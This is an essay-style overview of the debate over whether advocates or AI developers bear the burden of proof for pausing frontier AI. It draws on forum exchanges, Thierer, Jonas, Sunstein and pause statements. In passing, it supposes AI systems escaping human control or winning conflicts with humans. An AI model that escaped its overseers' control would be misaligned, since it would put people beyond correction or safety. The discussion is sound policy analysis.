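# Past technologies and the burden of proof for a moratorium on AI

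## The claim, and what "burden of proof" means in it

A moratorium on AI, or AI pause, is a halt to developing or using some class of AI systems, either for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Companies can adopt one voluntarily, and governments can impose one by law. Most proposals target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because supporters fear that such models could do very large and perhaps irreversible harm. Nobody can yet prove that this harm would or would not occur, so much of the dispute is about who has to convince whom and how strong the case has to be.

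In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an AI Pause Debate Week on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many regulars worry about threats to human survival. Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) at the AI research group EleutherAI, contributed *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Near the top, she wrote that since "we don't enforce pauses on most new technologies", she hoped readers would accept that "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium", meaning that the advocates have to convince others. She added that people should call for government action this heavy-handed only if it is clear that the benefits would "significantly outweigh the costs".

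### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Governments do not pause most new technologies.
2. What governments usually do with new technologies is presumably the right thing to do with the next one.
3. So those who want to pause AI bear the burden of proof.
4. So they must show clearly that the benefits of a pause would significantly outweigh its costs.

Belrose wrote down steps 1, 3 and 4. Step 2 is a reconstruction, but she needs it or something close to it, because step 1 is a claim about how often something happens, and no claim of that kind establishes what ought to happen or who has the burden of proof.

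One commenter under the essay called the deduction invalid and gave two other reasons why pauses might be rare. Governments might have failed, for bad reasons, to pause technologies that deserved it. Or very few technologies might have had a downside large enough to make a pause worth discussing, in which case the rarity of pauses is little evidence about a technology that has such a downside. A weaker version of step 2 can still be defended. The habit of not pausing is some evidence that not pausing is right, provided that the habit has mostly turned out well and that AI resembles the technologies on which people formed it. Unlike a bare appeal to what is normal, both conditions can be checked against history.

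The move from step 3 to step 4 is a separate claim, because a burden of proof is different from a standard of proof. The burden determines who loses if nobody makes a good enough case, and the standard determines what counts as good enough. A civil claimant and a criminal prosecutor both bear the burden, but the claimant only has to show that her version is more likely than not, while the prosecutor has to remove reasonable doubt. So someone could agree with Belrose that pause advocates must make their case and still say that they win if the expected benefits slightly outweigh the downsides. The commenter who objected to step 2 wanted roughly that rule, with every downside counted, including an allowance for unforeseen ones. Belrose wanted more than that, though she put no number on "significantly".

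Her essay starts with the burden of proof but does not rest on it. She also argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in at least three ways. It would confine alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems do what people intend) to experiments on models no stronger than GPT-4. It would make a sudden jump in capability more likely, because chips would keep improving during the pause and developers would use all of that improvement at once when it ended. And it would push research underground or into countries with looser rules. If she is right about these, the expected harms of a pause exceed its expected benefits, and it is a bad idea no matter who bears the burden of proof.

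The burden of proof matters if Belrose's three arguments turn out to be inconclusive. She conceded that predicting the future is hard and that parts of her picture were probably wrong. Her opening sentence sets a default for readers who finish the essay unsure whether a pause would help or hurt, which is to carry on without one. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause outside Meta's San Francisco office at the time, quoted that sentence in the comments and told Belrose that she could have stopped there, because it was their crux, the point on which their disagreement depended. Another commenter thought that two later claims, that AI safety will be easy and that AI systems are fully understandable, were far larger cruxes, but added that they largely depended on this one.

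### Four things people mean by it

"Burden of proof" has a fairly settled meaning in a courtroom. In arguments about policy people use it for at least four different things.

The burden of proof can be a duty in debate, where anyone who wants others to accept a claim must give reasons for it. A colleague who announces that the office lift is unsafe, for example, has to say why. If the colleague has no reasons to give, nobody has learned whether the lift is safe. The duty falls on every side, so Elmore must give reasons for thinking that a pause would help, and Belrose must give reasons for thinking that it would backfire.

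A burden of proof can mean a low prior, which is the probability someone gives to a claim before looking at the evidence particular to the case. A hiker who reports a wolf where nobody has seen one for a century needs better evidence than a hiker who reports a fox. On this reading, Belrose is arguing that pausing a new technology is seldom a good policy, so a proposal to pause AI probably isn't one either. But the prior depends on the reference class, the group of past cases it is drawn from, and it is hard to know which class to choose. A commenter offered two true generalizations that support opposite conclusions. People do not usually bring more intelligent life forms to live among them, which might put the burden on those who propose to do so. They also do not usually pause the writing of new computer programs, so the burden might instead fall on those who want a pause.

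A burden of proof can be a raised decision threshold. A jury that thinks a defendant is only probably guilty will still acquit him. Some invented numbers show how this works for a pause. Suppose that pausing costs *C* = 1 unit and would prevent a harm of *H* = 20 units that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Pausing has the better expected outcome whenever *pH* > *C*, so the threshold is *C/H*, or 5%. If benefits must be at least three times the costs, the condition becomes *pH* ≥ 3*C*, and the threshold rises to 15%. Someone who puts the probability at 2% rejects the pause under both rules, and someone who puts it at 40% accepts it under both. The burden changes the answer only for people whose estimates fall between 5% and 15%. Belrose's word "clear" adds a separate requirement about confidence in the estimate. Someone whose best guess is 20%, but who could easily be talked down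 to 3%, meets the threefold requirement but may still not have a clear case.

A low prior and a raised threshold are easy to confuse because both make a pause harder to justify. But a low prior is an initial estimate of *p* that evidence can change, while a raised threshold stays the same however much evidence comes in. Someone who lowers the prior because most technologies turned out fine, and then raises the threshold for the same reason, counts that history twice.

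Last, it can be a legal default, the state of the law if nobody proves anything. An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, whereas a bicycle company can sell a new model without approval. One of Belrose's defenders in the comments used this sense, arguing that current law does not provide for a compulsory pause and that inventing a new rule and forcing everyone to follow it generally requires some justification. This fairly describes who has to go to the legislature, but it leaves open whether the legislature should agree.

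Belrose's two sentences contain traces of all four. She asks her reader to grant something, as in a debate; she cites what governments do and don't enforce, which is a fact about the legal default; she reasons from most technologies to this one, which treats them as a prior; and she asks for a clear and significant margin, which is a threshold. People who answer her often address only one of these. For instance, someone can consistently think that a given new model is probably harmless and also want a law requiring its maker to show this before selling it. Regulators require certification for new aircraft designs even though most are sound. A person who says "the burden is on the developers" and means such a law will not persuade someone who hears a claim that most AI models are dangerous.

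### What people are proposing to pause

The debaters had nearly as much trouble with the word "pause". In *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the week, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reported that participants could not agree on its basic meaning. David Manheim, a participant who favours regulation, concluded afterwards that many opponents had been opposing something different from what supporters were suggesting. This affects the burden of proof because the drawbacks of a pause depend on which kind of pause is proposed.

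Most people had in mind a proposal made six months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By early May it had collected 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) pointed out at the time that they had not explained how anyone would verify the pause. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, while AI development in general continued.

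Unlike Belrose, the signatories put the burden of proof on developers. They said developers should build powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and that the protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wrote that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and listed human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new abilities) and eugenics. This does not contradict Belrose's step 1, because society can pause a few dangerous technologies and leave most alone. The argument is then about which group AI belongs to.

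Proposed pauses differ in how they would end. The 2023 letter set a minimum length but no condition for resuming. Alexander reports that the organisers of the debate week could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, and that people had signed the letter as a compromise between the policies they actually wanted. Some wanted a conditional pause. In one version, the leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous and wait for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasts. In another, which Manheim favoured, the pause lasts until governments have set up an agency like the FDA to examine frontier models. Others wanted an indefinite ban. A conditional pause can amount to the same thing if nobody can satisfy its condition. One supporter, commenting on Belrose's essay, said that any serious pause would be indefinite and lifted only on a global consensus that the alignment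 problem had been solved.

How a pause ends also determines who bears the burden of proof later. When a fixed pause runs out, development resumes unless someone makes a new case against it. Under a conditional pause, advocates have to win the argument only once, at the start. After that, those who want to resume development have to show that they have met the condition. So even if we fully accept Belrose's opening sentence, one successful campaign for a conditional pause could leave developers with the burden of proving safety.

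Pauses also differ in who takes part and what has to stop. A pause can involve a single company, a single country, or many countries under a treaty. A country that stops alone may lose its lead, while a treaty needs enforcement that reaches everyone. Belrose argued mainly against the pause she thought governments were likely to adopt, which was not international. The 2023 letter was about pausing training, the process that gives a model its abilities, whereas drug-style approval usually applies to release. If only release is on hold, a developer can keep testing the finished model and gathering evidence about it. A pause on training leaves no such model to test, which makes any demand for proof of safety much harder to satisfy.

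Most proposals since then have been for something longer than six months. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 asked for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, according to *Pause Advocacy*, an online overview of the movement. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes that phrase to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction, which includes slowing down as well as stopping. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a halt of about ten years on training new frontier models. Governments would bring this about by letting manufacturers produce only chips that can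 run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

No government has taken up anything of the kind. The United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus reported in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026). Any pauses have been voluntary and short. Most recently, Anthropic decided to delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The burden of proof, in the legal sense, is therefore still where Belrose said it was in 2023.

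People have taken three positions on whether the burden ought to be there. Belrose and those who agree with her hold that development should go on by default, and that anyone who wants to stop it must first show that stopping would do much more good than harm. Many supporters of a pause hold that the developers are the ones proposing something dangerous, so they must show that it is safe before going further. A third group would drop the burden altogether, estimate the harms and benefits of pausing and of not pausing as honestly as possible, and choose whichever is better.

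## The case that those who want a pause must prove it

Belrose's opening sentence applies a broader doctrine called permissionless innovation, which the American policy analyst Adam Thierer did much to popularise in a book of that name. Thierer holds that people should be free by default to try out new technologies and business models. Whoever wants to stop them bears the burden of proof, and the standard is high, since they must make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Society can deal with other problems if they turn up later, which assumes that they will still be fixable. Thierer thinks that people mostly learn what a technology is good or bad for by using it, and that a government which plans around the worst outcome also gives up the best ones. He therefore opposes the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to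 delay preventing it.

A group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve on human biology, once proposed a similar rule, which places the burden of proof on those who propose restrictive measures. A critic replied that no experiment or deduction could prove such a rule, and that it was unsurprising that transhumanists came up with it. That seems fair, so the rule needs supporting arguments. Its defenders argue that it follows custom, that coercion is wrong, that cost-benefit estimates are unreliable, and that the same caution would have stopped many other things.

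### Custom

In a 2023 essay on campaigning for a pause, Holly Elmore said she wanted to shift the burden of proof to "its rightful place", on the AI companies. A critic in the comments asked what made it rightful. The critic wrote that with virtually every new technology in history, nobody expected inventors to prove it safe before developing it. Society usually waits until a good part of the population has used an invention for a while, observes the dangers, and only then controls who can make, sell and use it. The critic's examples were the insecticide DDT, PCBs (chemicals once common in electrical equipment), leaded petrol and asbestos. Food and medicine are exceptions, but the FDA has required proof of safety only since 1938, so the critic saw approval before sale as a recent development, not a universal norm.

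Elmore's critic, who did not oppose regulating AI, asked where the burden of proof should lie before anyone knows whether the technology is dangerous. The critic pointed out that the common argument that AI companies must prove safety because AI is dangerous assumes its conclusion. If we have to pick a rule before we know, we should judge it by how it would do across all the technologies it would cover. The critic thought that demanding proof of safety from every earlier technology would have stifled a great deal of innovation. Waiting to regulate also has a practical advantage, because regulators who have watched people use a product for ten years know which parts of it hurt them. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* relays a similar argument from OpenAI, that releasing weaker versions first lets everyone learn and adapt, so nobody has to get a powerful version right on the first attempt.

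The trouble with the argument is its examples, all four of which are substances that did serious damage while society followed the custom. For leaded petrol, the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* dates the early warnings to 1922–1925 and the phase-down to 1977–1995, about half a century later. These cases show that society often acts late, and Elmore could agree with that. To show that acting late is the right policy, her critic would have to add up the harm the delays caused and compare it with what people gained from all the technologies that turned out fine.

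Another commenter denied that the custom is still in force. For the past half century or so, Western countries have made manufacturers and designers responsible for safety. Houses, bridges, consumer electronics and children's toys go through certification, and most countries license their engineers. Elmore's critic answered that governments wrote these rules after decades of experience with the products had revealed harm. The rules may well have begun that way, but they now also apply to bridges that nobody has built yet. The commenter added that engineers today are supposed to list a project's risks in advance, and found it somewhat perverse to protect innovation in one field by regulating it the way people did long ago.

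Someone else in the thread compared AI to a dragon, arguing that if a haulier proposed to move dragons in the same way as other livestock, it would be odd to make the objectors prove that dragons are different, given that they are massive, fly and breathe fire. Elmore's critic replied that those facts are a good reason to treat dragons differently, and so meet the burden of proof. The critic thought the case for AI risk had perhaps not met it, because most of the arguments so far were abstract and theoretical, a kind the critic considered notoriously unreliable. This reply implies that known properties can meet the burden before anyone has been harmed. The remaining disagreement is about whether we know enough about AI to say the same of it.

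By the end of the thread, two participants had nearly agreed to divide the burden. One proposed that outsiders should have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and that manufacturers should then have to show that each particular system is safe. This person thought surveys had already met the first requirement. Elmore's critic said the division made sense but thought it favored something like an FDA for AI, because a pause seems more like asking developers to prove that AI in general can be safe. One opponent replied that the world does not have a separate prohibition treaty for each model of nuclear weapon. Another saw little difference between a ban that exempts any system shown to be safe and an approval system under which every model is illegal until a regulator has reviewed it.

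### Coercion

Even if there were no custom to appeal to, a compulsory pause would still be a rule that some people force on others. Belrose's defender in the comments thought that any such rule needs some justification, and that people who simply carry on owe none. The defender asked whether you would have had a presumption against pausing bicycles until someone proved them safe. Most people would, even before looking at any accident figures. The defender's point was that we normally expect reasons from the person who wants to forbid something, not that AI is as safe as a bicycle.

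The case is stronger if the forbidden technology would have done people a lot of good. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today, and thinks this largely justifies speeding it up. In another forum discussion, a participant said that when a sick person dies, most people blame the disease and not whoever recently slowed scientific progress. An opponent replied by comparing a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Stopping a surgeon from saving your life harms you, and on this view a government that forcibly keeps AI companies from speeding up medical breakthroughs harms patients in the same way. Counting the delay as a harm assumes that patients were already entitled to fast progress, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

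It also seems reasonable to ask for a stronger justification the more coercion a policy needs, and a worldwide pause would need a great deal of it. Belrose later added a note to *AI pause will likely backfire* saying that a global pause would be bad even if governments managed to impose one, because the institutions enforcing it could become a permanent global tyranny. In the comments on her essay, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if the effort succeeded. David Manheim replied that people had made exactly this argument against stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote that governments have mostly contained those weapons without creating a totalitarian world government.

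The best reply to the bicycle example is that a cyclist mostly endangers himself, and if he knocks someone down, the victim can sue him. If supporters of a pause are right about the danger, AI developers are putting everyone else at risk without asking them, and the worst outcomes would leave nobody alive to sue. Even some opponents of regulation doubt that lawsuits are enough. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, is sceptical of most proposals for governing AI. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours he mocked the idea that liability law could deal with a terrorist who uses AI to start a pandemic, joking that he looked forward to suing Al-Qaeda. He thought that AI companies have some responsibility to prevent such widely discussed harms. So a principle against imposing things on people can count for or against a pause, depending on whether training a frontier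 model is itself an imposition.

The argument from a general dislike of coercion also doesn't by itself support a standard as high as Belrose's. Her defender asked only for *some* justification. A speed limit is a new rule that binds everyone too, and a modest expected saving of lives is enough to justify it.

### Fallible calculation

The same defender gave a separate argument for the higher standard in reply to the commenter who wanted a pause whenever its expected benefits even slightly outweigh its drawbacks. The defender agreed with that rule in theory but not in practice, and offered a thought experiment.

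Suppose you lead a country and have to decide whether to censor a radical professor whose views you are very confident are worthless. An adviser's cost-benefit analysis comes out slightly in favour of censorship. The adviser insists that it covers indirect effects, such as fear among other professors, some of whom may have valuable ideas, and you can't find any mistake in it. Belrose's defender thinks that it would often still make sense to leave the professor alone. Unless you are extremely confident in the method, a slight advantage in one analysis is weaker evidence than the general rule that governments shouldn't censor professors. In the same way, governments should have a general rule against banning new technologies over abstract arguments about potential harm, and should break it only on strong evidence or after very long examination.

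The other commenter replied with an example about a gun. Suppose you will probably starve unless you shoot a tiger, and your best estimate, all things considered, is that a new gun design is 51% likely to shoot you in the face and 49% likely to hit the tiger. You would drop the design, or at least stop and look at it more closely, even if you couldn't say exactly why you distrusted it. If you suspect that cost-benefit analyses of technology tend to leave out certain benefits, you should add a reasonable allowance for them, widen your margin of error, and then compare the two sides evenly. Someone who makes that allowance and also demands that a pause do far more good than harm has corrected for the same bias twice.

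The commenter's logic is sound, but the advice is hard to follow. An allowance for effects that nobody has identified is a guess, and people who already favour a policy can choose a guess that supports it. It is harder to manipulate a fixed rule in this way. Statisticians have a milder remedy, moving an unreliable estimate part of the way towards the prior, but they too need to know what the prior should be. So the argument depends on whether "don't ban new technologies" is as good a rule as "don't censor professors".

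The rule about professors has a strong record, because censors have so often been certain and wrong. Several writers claim a similar record for technology. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, urged people who fear AI to consider slowing it down as well as trying to make it safe. One response was that technological progress has been the main driver of humanity's success, and that this should establish "a huge prior against stopping almost any kind of technological development". Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of short posts, says that the base rate of overregulated technologies is quite high and that he struggles to name even one that is clearly underregulated today. Ball adds that mistakes in regulation are hard to undo. "Regulation invites path dependency", he told 80,000 Hours, and his big concern is that a well-meant rule could lock society into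 the future it was meant to prevent.

None of this is as solid as the record on censorship. Barnett's base rate is an impression, and he offers no count. Ball concedes that some technological revolutions went badly for the people who lived through them. He believes hunter-gatherers were taller and better nourished than the farmers who came after them, though he admits the evidence is disputed, and he calls the first decades of the Industrial Revolution quite brutal. Path dependency also works in both directions. When a technology spreads without rules, companies and customers come to rely on it, which gives them reason to resist rules later, however strong the evidence has become.

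Less is also at stake in the professor's case than with AI. If the government wrongly leaves him alone, some students hear bad ideas, and the government can reconsider next year. Suppose instead that the adviser sees a 5% chance that the professor is about to read out working instructions for causing a pandemic. Few leaders would fall back on the general rule or wait for strong evidence. Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that uncertainty calls for caution when the stakes are high. When other philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think there is no real risk or think we should ignore a real one, and he finds both positions pretty unreasonable. Most supporters of a pause think its benefits exceed its harms by more than a slim margin, so a rule for handling slim margins gives them little reason to change their minds.

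### Overreach

Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter. He replied in a blog post, *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* (2023). He did not find extreme caution about AI absurd, and said that a single major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to win him over. But he had four questions for the people who had signed:

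1. Would their reason for a pause have applied to basically any new technology, such as the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet?
2. Why six months, when it could have been six weeks or six years?
3. How would we ever know that it was safe to resume, or at least that pausing had become riskier than going on?
4. Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until about a week before, and if so, how could they now call it a threat to human existence?

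The first question is whether an argument for pausing AI would also have justified pausing earlier technologies. Someone might argue that we don't yet know the implications of AI and that terrible people will very probably misuse it, so we should stop until we are confident that they won't. Both premises were also true of the printing press. The speaker must therefore either find a reason that applies to AI in particular or accept that earlier generations should have paused too. Aaronson wrote that he would be less confused by signatories who openly accepted this and said that Europe should have paused the improvement of printing presses to avert its religious wars, that someone should have paused radio to prevent the rise of Hitler, and that we should have trusted governments to see all this coming. The person who wrote of a "huge prior" similarly complained that most of the arguments that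 win people over to slowing AI would apply equally well to a much larger set of technologies.

Such overreach could become policy through public opinion. Elmore had cited an American poll from August 2023 in which 76% of adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI. Her critic answered with a survey on genetically modified food in 20 countries. Majorities said that such food was unsafe in Russia (70%), Italy (62%), India (58%) and South Korea (57%). In Spain 47% said it was unsafe and 13% said it was safe. Australia was the only country where as many people said safe as unsafe (31% each). Yet after decades of study, there is a strong scientific consensus that these foods are safe. The critic guessed that many essential technologies would never have existed if their inventors had first needed democratic approval, and concluded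 that policy should rely far more on credible expert assessments than on public opinion.

But if we rely on experts, it matters that many AI experts are worried too. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the 2023 letter, and Manheim, arguing under Belrose's essay, spoke of a large consensus of experts that AI poses a risk to human survival. Gerald Monroe, his opponent there, did not deny that many experts were concerned, but said that their concern was different from empirical evidence and asked which measurement or benchmark showed the danger. Genetically modified food has both decades of studies and broad agreement about what they mean. The survey is a good reason not to settle AI policy by opinion poll, but it doesn't show whether the worried experts are wrong.

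Aaronson gave the best reply to his own four questions. He said that the people he calls the Orthodox can answer all of them. The Orthodox follow the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and want to halt the scaling of AI until someone solves the alignment problem. They believe AI is unlike any earlier technology because it could become to us what we are to orangutans. They think a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing, and that it will be safe to resume only when we understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad. They also find GPT-4 extremely impressive, and are terrified of it for that reason. Aaronson found this position consistent but was not persuaded. He saw too many gaps in the story of how training GPT-5 would lead to everyone's death, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 helping to save the world. Still, the Orthodox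 argument would not have justified stopping the printing press. A commenter under Elmore's essay could think of only three other technologies that anyone could seriously have called a threat to human survival: nuclear weapons, some bioweapons research, and perhaps CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer.

Alexis Hunt, one of Aaronson's readers, replied differently, accepting that the reasoning applies to any technology. Hunt would not delay a technology merely because of dangers that nobody has thought of. But if people can already name the dangers and governments have no rules to deal with them, Hunt thought there was a case for pausing while governments write the rules. Hunt suggested eighteen months, which is long enough to draft sensible rules and short enough to force governments to act promptly. This also answers Aaronson's third question, because development could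 resume once the rules were in place.

The economist Robin Hanson is not persuaded by the claim that AI is different. In *This time is always different* (2026), he points out that most big changes of the last few centuries were unprecedented in some respect, and that most people who fear the current change welcomed some of the earlier ones. He says opponents have often managed to block a change in some large region for a time, and that on average this has gone quite badly for the region. He accepts that each of these changes probably did risk huge losses, but he would need "concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad" compared with the others before resisting a particular one.

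Hanson then goes through the reasons people give, denying that AIs are an alien species, that they will merge into a single agent, and that their effects can't be forecast. He proposes insurance for lost jobs and liability to modestly deter the worse scenarios. He doesn't see why the remaining differences, such as AI's greater intelligence or the speed of the change, should make AI a special case. Part of his confidence comes from his unusual view that AIs are our descendants, and that we should expect them to disagree with us and win conflicts with us, as descendants do. He also says that we have never seen a committee hold back a change until it looked good and then allow it, because such committees typically keep blocking. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists imposed on themselves and soon lifted, is at least an awkward case for this claim.

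Hanson's readers raised two good objections to his use of the record. The first was that opponents of a change usually stop it when they are right, so the changes that went ahead would look better than the average proposal. The second was that his evidence comes from regions that blocked something while other regions went on with it, which let everyone see roughly what the first group had lost. During a global pause, there would be no such region to compare with.

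*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Hanson. It compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was one technology among many, but most of the others came to depend on it, and the author expects AI to drive nearly all economic growth in the same way. A commenter replied that growth would still accelerate to more than 5% a year if AI stopped improving in 2027, because companies would keep adapting it to uses like robotics. The author was very sceptical of this.

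The essay also denies that a threat to human survival is fundamentally new. A hunter-gatherer tribe was its members' whole world, and the arrival of farming brought war, slavery and population replacement that wiped out entire cultures. Life went on, and the author is glad of the result and would accept the same trade again, even if digital people largely replace us. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, rejects all such arguments, arguing that AI differs in kind from earlier cases and so the precedents do not apply. Even if the farming precedent does apply, it is not very comforting, because it puts people alive today in the position of the hunter-gatherers, who would have had good reason to ask the farmers for some proof of safety first.

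## The case that developers must prove safety

Holly Elmore thought that the burden of proof had its "rightful place" on the companies building advanced AI, but that everyone else currently had to prove the technology potentially dangerous. Custom can't justify placing the burden on the companies, because people can find customs that support either side. Supporters of her view mostly point to what developers know, who would suffer if developers are wrong, and the fact that some mistakes can't be undone.

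### Knowledge, risk and second chances

One commenter on Elmore's essay found it weird that the groups best able to demonstrate safety could instead tell other people to prove danger, and called this a really bad incentive. A developer has the model, its training records and the staff who built it, while outsiders mostly see what the company chooses to show them. Having to prove safety gives the company a reason to look for dangers, whereas it is better off not looking if outsiders have to prove them.

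This is a good argument for making developers produce evidence, but Elmore wants more. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to put evidence forward, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A legislature could give AI companies only the burden of production, so that they would have to test their models and publish the results but could carry on if the results were unclear.

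The argument from risk is that a company with a successful model keeps the revenue, while most victims of a catastrophe would be people who had no say in building the model. Executives may go ahead even if they take the danger seriously. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". They add that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Someone who reasons like Musk will not stop alone, so it makes sense for somebody else to decide. But outsiders share the benefits too. Patients who never paid an AI company would still take the medicines it helped to discover, so outsiders' stake in the outcome doesn't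 determine whether the default should be to stop.

The argument from irreversibility does support stopping. Waiting for harm before regulating only works if people survive to regulate. If we wrongly delay a safe system for a year, we lose a year of its benefits but can still build it afterwards, whereas we can't recover from building one that kills everyone. Opponents can fairly reply that the deaths of patients the system could have saved during the delay are also irreversible, and that a pause might create institutions nobody can later remove. The argument therefore gets weaker as the delay grows.

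### The precautionary principle

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made an early version of this case in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). Jonas thought that older ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close by and soon visible, whereas modern technology has effects that people can't foresee. He concluded that when the stakes are high and forecasts conflict, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He held that people may gamble with what is theirs, and sometimes with what belongs to others, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole. He allowed an exception for gambles needed to avert a supreme evil, but not for those meant to make a tolerable life wonderful. On that view, the promise of great prosperity would not justify even a small risk of extinction from AI.

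Jonas wrote about what people owe to future generations, but did not propose a rule of procedure. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmental campaigners proposed one in January 1998, after meeting at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. Their Wingspread Statement says that if an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponent, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. It also calls for an open, democratic process that examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle. The weaker version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 covers only cost-effective measures against serious damage, and does not assign the burden of proof.

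Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent because it forbids every option, including regulation. A slow drug regulator keeps good medicines from patients as well as bad ones, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If anything that threatens health must wait until its proponent proves it safe, then these regulations must wait too. Sunstein thought people fail to notice this because they apply the principle only to the dangers they find vivid.

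His objection applies to an AI pause. Belrose thinks a pause would push research to less careful countries and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended. Elmore can't prove that this won't happen, just as OpenAI can't prove that its next model is harmless. If a pause counts as an activity that threatens harm, the Wingspread rule forbids both the pause and the training of that model.

One reply is that the rule applies to people who start something new, and that refraining isn't an activity. This makes the rule consistent, but it doesn't explain why harm from refraining should count for less. Sunstein himself preferred to narrow the principle, and accepted special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harms, taking the precautions' downsides into account. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrowed it differently, to guard against the worst case when we have no reliable probabilities,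 when the worst outcome is unacceptable, and when we care relatively little about gaining more than the safe option offers. The first two conditions plausibly hold for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The third is doubtful, since people who oppose a pause expect AI to cure diseases that are killing them or their parents.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, would require a precaution to pass the same test that justifies it. If a merely conceivable route from AI to catastrophe is enough to justify a pause, then a merely conceivable route from a pause to permanent tyranny is enough to rule the pause out. Supporters of a pause therefore need a standard of evidence that the danger of AI meets and the danger of a pause does not. Such a standard may well be possible, but supporters have to argue for it, and saying that developers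 bear the burden of proof is not enough.

### Danger in principle, then safety in practice

One way to set that bar, proposed by a participant in Elmore's thread, is to divide the burden. Outsiders would first have to show that the technology could be dangerous in principle, and only then would makers have to show that each system is safe. This avoids assuming that AI is dangerous when deciding who must prove whether it is. It also would not have required makers of bicycles or printing presses to prove their products safe, because nobody could have shown that either was dangerous in principle, or at least not that it threatened everyone's survival.

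The commenter illustrated the idea with nuclear technology. Someone who knows nothing about it has no cause for alarm on hearing of a "power plant", or of people digging up ore and refining it, so those who are worried have to explain why. But the commenter thought that once they had made the theoretical case, the makers of nuclear weapons should have had to show that an accident was unlikely, even before the first test explosion, let alone Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

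The nuclear weapons example is hard to dispute, but it depends on how physicists made the theoretical case. They had measured how uranium atoms split and could calculate roughly what a chain reaction would do. For AI, the commenter relied on surveys, which show that experts are worried but not whether they are right. Elmore's critic thought that OpenAI shouldn't have to prove GPT-5 safe before releasing it, and that heavy controls should wait until concrete harms were clearer. Another participant then asked whether the critic would accept regulation before training if a single AI system escaped human control and its makers managed to shut it down. People who agree on two stages can still disagree about whether moving to the second requires a theory, an incident or a disaster.

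The nuclear case also shows why it matters who judges the second stage. Before the first test in July 1945, physicists in the American bomb programme examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. But they were checking their own work in secret, and everybody else on Earth would have suffered from any mistake without knowing that the question had been raised.

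### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, which should not be lifted before scientists widely agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and the public firmly supports it. When the blogger Zvi reproduced the statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 32,214 people had signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

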